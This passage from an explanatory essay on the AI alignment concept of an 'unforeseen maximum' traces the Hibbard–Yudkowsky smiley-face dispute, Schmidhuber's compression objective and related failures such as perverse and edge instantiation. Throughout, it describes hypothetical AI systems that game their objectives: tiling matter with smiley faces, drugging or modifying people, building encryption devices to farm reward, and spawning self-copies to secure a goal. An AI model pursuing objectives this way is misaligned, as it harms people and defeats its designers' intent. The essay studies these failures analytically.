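# Unforeseen maximum: when an AI objective scores highest on an option its designers never considered

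## The proposal to train AI on human smiles, and the dispute it started

An unforeseen maximum is an option that scores higher on an AI system's objective than anything the designers considered, but is much worse by the designers' own values. It arises when designers choose an objective because they expect a good outcome to score highest on it, but the system's search finds a bad outcome that scores higher.

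The objective is the rule the AI uses to score outcomes. A policy is a complete course of action open to the AI, and a maximizer is an agent that takes whichever available policy it expects to score highest. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* opens with the usual example, in which designers tell an AI to produce smiles. They expect it to make people happy, since happy people smile. But a powerful enough maximizer could choose the policy of converting all matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces, which would yield far more smiles.

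Arbital was a website intended as a successor to Wikipedia. When its makers abandoned it in 2017, it held a large body of writing on mathematics and on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In 2025 the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong moved that writing to its own site, as announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Much of the alignment material came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His page on unforeseen maxima is undated, but *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, the LessWrong team's selection from the site, dates the writing to about 2015 to 2017. The smiley-face example is roughly a decade older and began as an attack on one person's proposal.

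### What Hibbard proposed

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote a column on visualization for the periodical *Computer Graphics*. He devoted one of these columns, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), to machine intelligence. He expected intelligent machines within about a century and much more intelligent ones soon after, and he asked how people could stay safe around them.

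Hibbard rejected rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. Laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer would. He preferred to work on the machine's motives. Learning needs values that reinforce some behaviors and discourage others; in animals these include eating and avoiding pain. Hibbard wanted the machine's basic value to be love for all humans. Under his proposal, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them.

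Critics usually stop there, but Hibbard added in the column that machines could learn to predict future human happiness, and that engineers could use those predictions as values too, along with predicted measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximized average human happiness might be rewarded for behavior that killed unhappy people. He took as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

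That warning describes an unforeseen maximum, so Hibbard already understood in 2001 that a well-meant objective can score highest on a terrible outcome. But he did not apply the same suspicion to the happiness recognizer.

### Mannequins, 2003

The dispute took place in a mailing-list thread that Hibbard opened in May 2003 with a critique of the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organization was then called. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) complained first of all that the institute neglected politics. By the end of the month, the two were arguing about Hibbard's own design. On 29 May, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy it with "euphoride", apparently a euphoria drug, or with quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical power to replace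 humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

Hibbard replied the next day that this did not describe intelligence. In his view, an intelligent mind is built around a simulation of the world, which it uses to predict the long-term effects of its behavior. Such a mind would come to equate human happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and would act on that model. He gave the example of a baby, which starts out attached to warmth, milk and smiles and, through learning, develops a rich set of values about its mother. He also used himself as an example, saying that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but that it never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

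This is convincing as a description of a husband, but not of Hibbard's machine. In his design, the recognizer's output is the reward, and a rich model of the world makes the machine better at predicting which actions will bring reward. If mannequins set off the recognizer, a better model will predict that too. Hibbard needed the learned associations to take over from the original signal, as he believed they do in a child. He asserted that this would happen in any truly intelligent AI, but didn't describe what would make it happen.

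He did make one fair criticism of the institute's guidelines. He said that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values concrete enough to build, and that the guidelines avoided it only by leaving their value words undefined. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection to the recognizer.

### Smiley faces, 2006

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). In the chapter on AI, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 passage as an example of technical failure and asked whether an AI hard-wired in this way, given the power, would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

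Yudkowsky paired the quotation with a story about the US Army, which he told more fully in a later essay, *Magical Categories* (2008). Researchers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts 100 new photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true. The story works as a parable about learning from labeled examples, but it is not evidence of anything the army did.

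Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, raised three objections the next day. He said he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. He also said he had revised his idea in a 2004 paper, replacing the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning what happiness looks like, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognizes. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a public statement also from 2006, Hibbard made his second objection more sharply. He argued that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

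Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that greater intelligence would not help, because "The AI *is* the code." The AI does not get to review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, since the AI judges with whatever the training produced. He added that training would miss the problem because a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody can mark that outcome as "not a smile". Once the AI can do it, its makers' frowns count for little against so many smileys.

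Hibbard then asked whether the claim was that his kind of system would fail at intelligence, or that it would succeed at intelligence and fail at friendliness. If the claim was about friendliness, he wrote on 7 June, Yudkowsky should attack a strong version of the design, and Hibbard listed six features of one. It would recognize emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it never gained by killing unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change the number of people, and it would give unhappiness extra weight. It would also model what made each person happy in the long run, and how people affected one another. In the same message he repudiated the hard-wiring he had proposed in 2001.

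### Telling a smiley from a smile

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that he meant friendliness. He conceded that a superintelligence could certainly tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling human, and that even an ordinary neural network could, since the two images contain different pixels. But he argued that sorting the images into "counts as a smile" and "does not count" uses information that is in neither image.

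In his illustration, the training data contain three smiles labeled plus, and various dogs, cats, boats and a car labeled minus. Later the AI meets new smiles, galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. One rule puts only the human smiles in the plus group, another puts the smileys there too, and both fit the training data perfectly. Which one the AI has learned depends on how it generalizes. In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky added a count of the possible rules. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ such images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to divide them into plus and minus. No feasible set of examples narrows that down to a single rule, so most of the narrowing has to come from the learner's built-in leanings.

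The astronomical number of possible rules proves less than it seems to, because every successful learner faces it. People do too, and they still mostly agree on what a smile is. Hibbard made roughly this point in his best message, sent on 15 June. He argued that humans depend on a shared consensus about classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn that consensus if it is rewarded for agreeing with humans. The consensus that a molecular smiley is not a human is about as firm as any.

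This is a strong answer to the charge of misclassification, and Yudkowsky never showed that a capable learner would get the smiley case wrong. But he had already argued on 12 June that rewarding agreement would move the problem from smiles to approval, since the AI could build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could reply that the consensus excludes the speakers too. The argument then returns to whether the system learned the concept its makers had in mind, and neither man had an experiment to settle it.

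*Magical Categories* contains a better argument, in a few lines near the end. Suppose Hibbard succeeds completely, and the AI's concept covers every human expression that he would call a smile and nothing else. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and start making copies. This argument doesn't depend on a recognition error, so the charge of contradiction doesn't apply to it. The objective is at fault, because smiles are only a sign of what Hibbard cared about. But the argument does require that the AI be rewarded for smiles and little else, and Hibbard included predicted happiness and quality-of-life measures to prevent that. The copied faces are therefore a weaker objection to his full 2001 column than to the three sentences of it that open *Magical Categories*.

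The dispute rests on the difference between understanding a goal and having it. An AI may understand what its designers meant by happiness, but it will use that understanding to pursue whatever its objective rewards. Hibbard came close to this distinction on 8 June 2006, in an exchange with Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list. Powell suggested that an AI built to make people happy would find their brains' pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize such a person as having long-term life satisfaction. He asked why an AI that understood people as well as Powell did would do something Powell could see they would not want. Powell answered, "*I* care about what people say they want."

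Powell's answer rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that agents of any level of intelligence can exist with any kind of goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, derived it from David Hume's observation that statements about what is do not settle what ought to be. An agent's preferences contain information that its beliefs do not. For example, if a mind prefers a galaxy of happy, varied civilizations to a galaxy of paperclips, one can trace where that preference entered its workings, and then imagine a nearly identical mind with the same knowledge and the opposite preference.

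If the thesis is true, Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails, since one mind can both control a galaxy and value smiley faces. But the thesis only concerns which minds are possible, not which goals a given training method will produce, so it cannot show that Hibbard's machine would have made smiley faces. Yudkowsky sometimes wrote as though it would; in the 2003 thread he called Hibbard's reinforcement design "invariably fatal".

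The dispute continues, though it is less clearly framed. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes an AI that is supposed to maximize happiness, notices that happy people smile, and adopts the number of smiling faces as its measure. He sides with Hibbard, arguing that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. But in Hibbard's design the engineers choose the measure and build it in, and the AI uses its intelligence to score well on it, so this objection does not apply. Heylighen also denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, which in his view absorb human values from text along with human knowledge. Whether he is right depends on evidence about trained systems, which neither side had in 2006.

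### The error Hibbard admitted

In the spring of 2012, Hibbard agreed in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) that advanced AI poses an existential risk. That September he published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, withdrawing the idea he had set out in 2001, 2004 and 2008. In its last version, the AI was to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". The error, he wrote, was that the AI would get the most reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still called the claim about smiley faces mistaken, and said that his admission of the true error had made it moot.

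Hibbard was entitled to keep the two apart. A machine could remodel people to be easily pleased without confusing anything with a face, though Yudkowsky's most famous image does suggest that kind of confusion. Hibbard also had a legitimate complaint about how Yudkowsky used his work. Yudkowsky kept quoting the 2001 passage after Hibbard had repudiated it, saying that the later papers had no paragraph as clear to outsiders, and he dismissed the six-point scenario as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" without addressing its points.

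On the main question, though, Hibbard's note is evidence against his own position. He had chosen life satisfaction as the objective because the best way he could see to score well on it was to give people good lives. Altering the people scores higher, and he thought it plainly worse. That is an unforeseen maximum in the full sense, and it came from the careful version of his proposal, which didn't involve smiley faces. Others had already raised crude forms of this option. Yudkowsky named a drug alongside the mannequins in 2003, and Powell brought up pleasure centers in 2006. Hibbard had answered both by explaining that an intelligent machine would know better.

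## The definition and the argument, step by step

Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital generalizes Hibbard's mistake about life satisfaction by comparing the search designers make in their heads with the search the AI makes.

Let $U$ be the objective and $V$ the designers' own values. Nobody knows exactly what a policy $\pi$ will lead to, so the definition uses expected scores. $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is the average score on $U$ over the outcomes that might follow from $\pi$, with likelier outcomes counting for more, and $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi]$ is the same average for $V$. $\Pi_N$ is the set of policies that the designers considered, and $\Pi_M$ is the set that the AI searches. The copy of the page on LessWrong gives three conditions, in which "arg max" means the policy with the highest score:

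- Of the policies the designers considered, $\pi_1$ scores highest on the objective: $\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_N} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_1$.
- Of the policies the AI searches, $\pi_0$ scores highest: $\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_0$.
- By the designers' own values, $\pi_0$ is far worse than $\pi_1$: $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$.

The designers also believe that $\pi_1$ would do good, which is why they want to build the AI. They may be right about $\pi_1$ and every other policy on their list, but they mistakenly left out $\pi_0$. $\pi_0$ doesn't have to be catastrophic, since a policy that merely loses most of the good $\pi_1$ would have done also meets the third condition.

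### A small example

Suppose designers tell an AI to produce smiles. The table below uses invented numbers. $U$ is the number of extra smiles per day, and $V$ is the designers' rating of the result, from −100 to 100.

| Policy | $U$ (extra smiles per day) | $V$ (designers' rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tell jokes | 1 billion | 5 |
| Cure diseases | 4 billion | 80 |
| Keep everyone on a euphoric drug | 500 billion | −60 |
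| Turn all matter into molecular smiley faces | $10^{30}$ | −100 |

The designers think of the first three policies. Of these, curing diseases scores highest, and the designers also like it best, so the objective looks excellent. If the AI can also drug people, drugging them becomes the new maximum. The top score rises from 4 billion to 500 billion, and the designers' rating of the chosen policy drops from 80 to −60. Once the AI can make molecular smiley faces, making them becomes the maximum, and the rating falls to −100.

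One part of this is certain. When a set of options grows, its highest score cannot fall, because everything that was available before is still available:

$$\Pi_N \subseteq \Pi_M \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_N} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

But this only concerns $U$, and the rating in the last column can be high or low. If the only new option had been to end poverty, with 10 billion extra smiles and a rating of 95, the maximizer would have switched to that and the designers would have been delighted. People want very capable AI partly for surprises of this kind. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) called the ability to find plans that programmers never imagined a "double-edged sword". The argument needs further assumptions to conclude that a new maximum will be bad.

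### The four premises

The conclusion that a well-meant objective will lead to a disaster depends on four premises:

1. The AI searches options that its designers missed.
2. The AI takes the option that scores highest on its objective.
3. The objective omits much of what the designers value.
4. Nobody catches the difference in time.

Even simple programs provide support for premise 1. Soares describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator if it had run on an abstract model of a circuit board with every feature that people thought relevant. It ran on real hardware instead, and it turned the printed tracks of its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines, which the designers had not considered.

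Premise 2 is true of a maximizer by definition, but an AI that needed only 4 billion extra smiles might stop at curing diseases. Premise 4 is not part of the definition. An unforeseen maximum exists as soon as the three conditions hold, even if an engineer notices it the same day, but it does harm only if nobody notices it.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which makes a bad result likely but not certain. An objective can leave something out and still have its maximum in a good place if what it rewards also produces what was left out. In the first three rows of the table, smiles and the designers' rating rise together. Yudkowsky expects this pattern to fail under a powerful search because he thinks human values are complex and fragile.

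### Complexity and fragility of value

Value is complex, in this sense, if no short rule could generate a full description of what people want. Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom and adventure.

Yudkowsky argues that an item can't be dropped from the list just because it is a means to another. Freedom tends to make people happier, so an AI that maximizes happiness but can only make small changes to the world will provide a little more freedom if that is its best option. A powerful AI has other options. It would get the most happiness from a large number of brains set permanently to maximum happiness, which have no use for freedom.

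Specifying happiness also takes a lot of detail. In Yudkowsky's illustration, programmers ask for worthwhile happiness, and the AI proposes a universe of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a person in a perfect simulation. The programmers then explain that relationships should be real, and have to say what a good relationship is. Each correction gives the AI a fact it could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

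On Arbital, Yudkowsky compares the search for a simple but adequate objective to the search for a 1,000-byte program that prints something close to the text of *Hamlet*. A thousand bytes hold about a thousand characters, and the play has about 30,000 words. The comparison draws on a counting argument. There are $2^{8000}$ different strings of 1,000 bytes but only $2^{7920}$ possible programs of 990 bytes, so at most about one string in $2^{80}$, or roughly $10^{24}$, has a description even ten bytes shorter than itself. (*Complexity of value* puts the fraction at less than 1 in 1,024, which is true but much too cautious.)

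The counting argument applies to strings picked at random, but evolution and culture produced human values and may have left patterns in them that a short rule could capture. Ordinary compression software shrinks even *Hamlet* to less than half its size, although nowhere near 1,000 bytes. Yudkowsky concedes that no single proof covers every proposal for a simple objective. The counting argument reasonably puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes one, but it is weaker than the comparison with *Hamlet* suggests. It also leaves open whether an AI could learn complex values from people instead of having them written in by hand.

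Value is fragile if omitting a small part of it from an objective loses a much larger share of the benefit. Complexity without fragility would be less of a problem, because an objective that captured 95 percent of what people value could still deliver 95 percent of the benefit. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness with 50 bytes missing. The result could be worth nothing, because the missing bytes might be the ones that require a conscious being to experience the happiness.

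This figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Soares likewise assumes fragility and says that arguing for it is beyond the scope of his paper. Fragility is more plausible for some parts of Frankena's list than for others. Leaving out consciousness would plausibly ruin everything, while leaving out adventure would presumably make the world duller but not worthless. The danger therefore depends on which parts an objective omits.

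### Schmidhuber's compression objective

Arbital's main example, apart from the smiley faces, is a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA. According to Yudkowsky's account there, Schmidhuber proposed in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit that the best and most moral objective for an AI was to keep improving the compression of its sensory data. He expected this to lead the AI to do science and make art.

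The idea is more appealing than it sounds. To compress data is to store it in fewer bits by using a pattern in it. As Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, points out, Newton's law of gravity compresses a great many observations of falling apples, because one short formula predicts them all. His agent stores everything it observes, keeps improving its compression program, and receives a reward in proportion to the bits that each improvement saves. If $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that program $p$ needs to store the history $h$, the reward for finding a better program is

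$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

Such an agent gets no reward from a dark room, because there is nothing left to compress, or from white noise, such as static on a screen, because it can never be compressed. The agent looks for data that it cannot compress yet but expects to learn to compress. Schmidhuber argued that this drive also explains much of human curiosity, music and humor.

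He had already removed one bad maximum from his own work. In 1990 he described a system that earned reward whenever it failed to predict its observations, on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. In follow-up work in 1991, he pointed out that such a system would seek out noise, where prediction always fails. Rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error removed that incentive.

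During questions after the 2009 talk, Yudkowsky described an option that still scores extremely well. The AI builds a device that picks a random secret key, uses it to encrypt a very regular stream of data, shows the AI the encrypted data, and then reveals the key.

Suppose that the stream is a gigabyte of zeros, which is 8 billion bits. Good encryption makes it look like noise to anyone without the key, so the AI needs about 8 billion bits to store what it has seen. Then the device reveals a key of 256 bits. The AI can now replace the whole recording with the key and a short program that encrypts a gigabyte of zeros. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the gain is

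$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 - 10{,}256 = 7{,}999{,}989{,}744 \text{ bits}.$$

The device can then pick another key and start again. It has to keep each key hidden at first, because an AI that already knew the key would compress the stream as it arrived and gain nothing.

This is close to the best possible score for any policy, because the AI cannot save more bits than it has taken in, and here it saves more than 99.999 percent of them. Science scores much lower, since much of what scientists observe is either already predictable or plain noise, and neither earns reward. Schmidhuber estimated that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate the AI would watch static for 22 hours, receive the key, and go back to watching static. In the definition's terms, $\pi_1$ is doing art and science and $\pi_0$ is building the device. Schmidhuber's rule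 against noise does not exclude $\pi_0$, because the stream only looks like noise until the key arrives.

In Schmidhuber's paper, the curiosity reward works alongside an external reward for solving problems that people set. The agent pursues compression for its own sake when there is no external reward, or when it doesn't know how to get more external reward. The paper doesn't propose compression as the only thing an AI should value, so the example is a stronger objection to the talk, as Yudkowsky reports it, than to the paper.

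Schmidhuber seems not to have answered the objection in print. The nearest thing to a reply is *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), a two-page conference paper in which Looks thanks him for helpful discussion. It discusses a version of the objection that Steve Rayhawk raised in 2009, with a random number generator in place of encryption. A short "seed" determines a long sequence of numbers that looks random, and the agent gains when it learns the seed.

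Looks showed that the objection depends on how the agent measures compression. If the agent counts only the length of the program and ignores running time, it can describe the sequence briefly even before it learns the seed, using a program that tries every seed until one fits. Learning the seed then saves nothing. The same method would work on the gigabyte of zeros, but the agent would have to try up to $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) keys, which no real computer could do. Looks concluded that the objection stands for agents with limited computing power, the kind that Schmidhuber's principle is meant for.

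Looks suggested fixing this by weighting the data in advance, so that compressing a pseudorandom sequence would earn nothing while compressing books or images of human faces would earn something. He admitted that this was less elegant. The fix adds information to the objective about what people find interesting, which we would expect to be necessary if value is complex.

Schmidhuber missed the maximum in this example, but a member of his audience found it during questions. Designers who invite critics to attack an objective can therefore learn of more options before they build anything, which weakens premises 1 and 4. They still can't treat a failed search as proof that no unforeseen maximum remains. As Soares argues, the best option anyone has imagined may be good, but a superintelligent search may find something else.

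### Why designers might miss the option

Schmidhuber was an expert on compression, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain his oversight. In Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, Yudkowsky offers several psychological explanations as conjectures. He tells readers who doubt that the oversight is dangerous to read the main argument first, because explaining why people make a mistake does not show that they have made one.

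Designers may miss an option because people search only for options they would like. Someone with a stuck jar does not consider dynamite, and someone who wants more smiles does not consider molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky notes that this explanation seems too broad, because chess players regularly find their opponents' best moves, which they do not like.

He answers that taking another agent's perspective may require a separate mental step, which people skip when they feel warmly about the AI they are imagining. People may also be able to take this step only for familiar motives. They can easily picture an opponent who wants to win, or an AI that hates people, but human ancestors never met a creature that wanted something like tiny smiley faces. This is plausible, but it makes the conjecture harder to test, because any designer who finds the bad option can be said to have taken the extra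 step.

People may also overlook strange options. Hardly any everyday problem has a solution involving tiny molecular objects, so people don't think to consider such solutions.

Experiments give these two conjectures some support. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked people for the first number they thought of for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Other participants estimated the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the typical first thought fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

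In a second experiment, 400 people read about an invented hobby called "flubbing" and saw how many minutes a week others spent on it. The first amount that came to mind averaged 34 minutes among those who read that it was unhealthy and 60 among those who read that it was healthy. The best-fitting model multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was. On that model, an option that is both unheard of and terrible will hardly ever come to mind. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and reached a similar view of the actions people consider by default. But Bear and colleagues asked for first thoughts within five seconds, and these are a poor guide to what a researcher will find in years of work on an objective.

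Yudkowsky also conjectures that people confuse what helps with what is best. Science improves compression, but that doesn't mean a compression maximizer will do science, unless nothing else improves compression more. People may imagine an AI that pursues compression as a sort of hobby and is satisfied with a reasonable amount. This would explain Yudkowsky's impression that people who miss the bad option never searched for it.

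That impression does not fit his own two main examples. Schmidhuber had noticed that his objective made noise attractive, and he changed the objective to prevent this. Hibbard had warned in 2001 that a machine might gain by killing unhappy people. Each of them looked for and found a bad maximum, dealt with it, and then trusted the result too much.

Yudkowsky also reports that many people still resist after someone points out the higher-scoring option. He suggests that they argue like an employee who wants a raise and tells the boss that a raise would make the project more efficient. The employee does not look for cheaper ways to make the project efficient and doesn't welcome hearing about one. Similarly, someone who wants AI to produce art and science may argue that these serve the AI's objective best, and treat the suggestion of a better way as an attack.

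People may resist objections to an objective more strongly when it is noble. Yudkowsky calls this the apple pie problem. Someone proposes that an AI needs only one goal, such as democracy, freedom or apple pie, and hears any objection as criticism of that goal. But a universe containing only apple pie would be a poor one even if apple pie is very good, and people can value freedom highly without wanting an AI to maximize it at the expense of everything else.

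Yudkowsky cites only his own experience of such arguments as evidence of this resistance, and he admits that ordinary stubbornness can also be a powerful force. Some people who resisted him also had reasons. Hibbard, for example, disputed that the molecular smiley faces would score highest.

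## How it differs from four related failures

Perverse instantiation, a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), means satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats its makers' intention. Edge instantiation is the tendency of a maximum to lie at an extreme of the option space that looks bizarre to people. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* treats it as a special case of unforeseen maximum, which is in turn a special case of perverse instantiation. The other two failures arise over time: an AI adopts a nearest unblocked strategy after its designers forbid a bad option, and a context disaster occurs when an AI that behaved well gains new options.

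### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom's definition, which Wolf-Brenner quotes in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, covers an AI that satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". John Danaher retells Bostrom's main example in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile and expect it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyzes people's facial muscles into permanent smiles because that takes less work. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

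Wolf-Brenner argues that the word "intentions" makes the definition too vague. Wolf-Brenner's example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move one time in 10,000, and its designers had not specifically intended it. If any unintended route to a goal counts as perverse, then so do Move 37 and most of the discoveries people hope to get from AI. Wolf-Brenner suspects that the term reflects a confusion of "unintended" with "unanticipated".

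The definition of an unforeseen maximum avoids this problem because it requires the AI's option to be far worse by the designers' own values. AlphaGo doesn't meet that requirement, since its designers wanted it to win and it did.

Wolf-Brenner also argues that an AI does nothing wrong by pursuing an incomplete goal, just as someone does nothing wrong by making a ham and cheese sandwich for a person they don't know is vegetarian. This is a fair point about blame, but in both cases the person still doesn't get what they need.

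### Edge instantiation and Russell's observation

Edge instantiation adds the prediction that the bad option will often be at an extreme. It draws on Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), which considers a system that optimizes a function of $n$ variables when its objective depends on only $k$ of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the result very much.

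The molecular smiley faces show how this works. Suppose an AI has a fixed mass $M$ of material, and its objective counts only the number $N$ of smiling faces. If each face has mass $m$, then

$$N = \frac{M}{m}.$$

The objective doesn't mention $m$, but halving $m$ doubles $N$. The AI therefore makes the smallest faces that still count as faces. At 100,000 carbon atoms a face, one kilogram of carbon yields about $5 \times 10^{20}$ faces. An AI that picked at random among everything that counts as a smiling face might sometimes produce an ordinary one, but a maximizer picks the smallest. This is why Arbital denies that the ambiguity of the word "smile" fully explains the outcome.

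Extreme solutions also occur in ordinary planning. In *Optimized Diet*, a section of a linear programming textbook, a restaurant owner has to add vitamins and fiber to each dish as cheaply as possible, using carrots, cabbage and pickled cucumbers from the cellar. The objective doesn't include taste, and the cheapest solution is 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber.

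*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a version of Russell's observation. In its model, people want more of every attribute of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a floor. The AI's objective counts only some of the attributes. If the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts, and score higher, so it could not have finished. This proof depends on the trade-off. Russell was right to write "often", because the AI has no reason to change a variable that doesn't compete with the objective for anything.

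Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster; Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result "may not even be suboptimal". Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has $x = y \approx 3.32$, which totals about 6.64. An AI that maximizes happiness alone ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each.

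The outcome depends heavily on the lowest value beauty can take. If beauty could fall to −10, the AI would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.68.

Adding the missing attributes to the objective doesn't guarantee a good maximum either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant AI whose objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its budget forces a choice between many cheap meals and fewer good ones. If the objective weighs quantity and satisfaction wrongly, it can score highest when the AI sacrifices satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

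### The cauldron

One natural response is to give the AI a goal that it can finish. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains why this may not help, using the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Arbital puts numbers on the same case. If the objective counts water, then 4 buckets are good and 4,000 are better, so the broom floods the workshop. Suppose Mickey instead sets $U = 1$ if the cauldron holds at least 4 buckets and $U = 0$ otherwise. More water now earns nothing, but the broom still maximizes its expected score, which is

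$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = 1 \times P(\text{full} \mid \pi) + 0 \times P(\text{not full} \mid \pi) = P(\text{full} \mid \pi).$$

After 4 buckets, the broom may be 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full. It can raise that to 99.99 percent by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks or somebody removes water, so it builds the copies. Soares adds that the cauldron might leak, or that "full" might require water slightly above the brim.

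Bostrom made the same argument about an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more. Bostrom listed this as a separate failure, infrastructure profusion, but Danaher considers it a form of perverse instantiation.

The argument assumes that the broom loses no points for the extra effort. If it lost more than 0.0009 points for flooding the workshop, it would stop at 4 buckets. But to include such penalties, Mickey would have to think beforehand of flooding and of everything else a broom might do to gain 0.0009 points.

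Mickey could also give up maximization. A satisficer accepts any policy that reaches a threshold, such as an expected score of 0.999. But flooding the workshop reaches it too, and Arbital points out that some other stage of the program could then select flooding, for example if the part that suggests plans favors those that need the least disk space. The satisficer might also reach the threshold by building a maximizer. Even so, the argument is much weaker for a satisficer, which might choose flooding, than for a maximizer, which will choose it whenever it improves the odds. Danaher discusses a similar reply from Bostrom about probability thresholds and admits that he doesn't know what to make of it.

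### Whether the three failures are nested

According to Arbital, perverse instantiation is a broader category than unforeseen maximum. For example, designers might realize that their AI would paralyze people's faces if it could, but wrongly conclude that it never will be able to. If the AI then did it, the result would violate their intentions, but it would not be an unforeseen maximum because they had considered the option.

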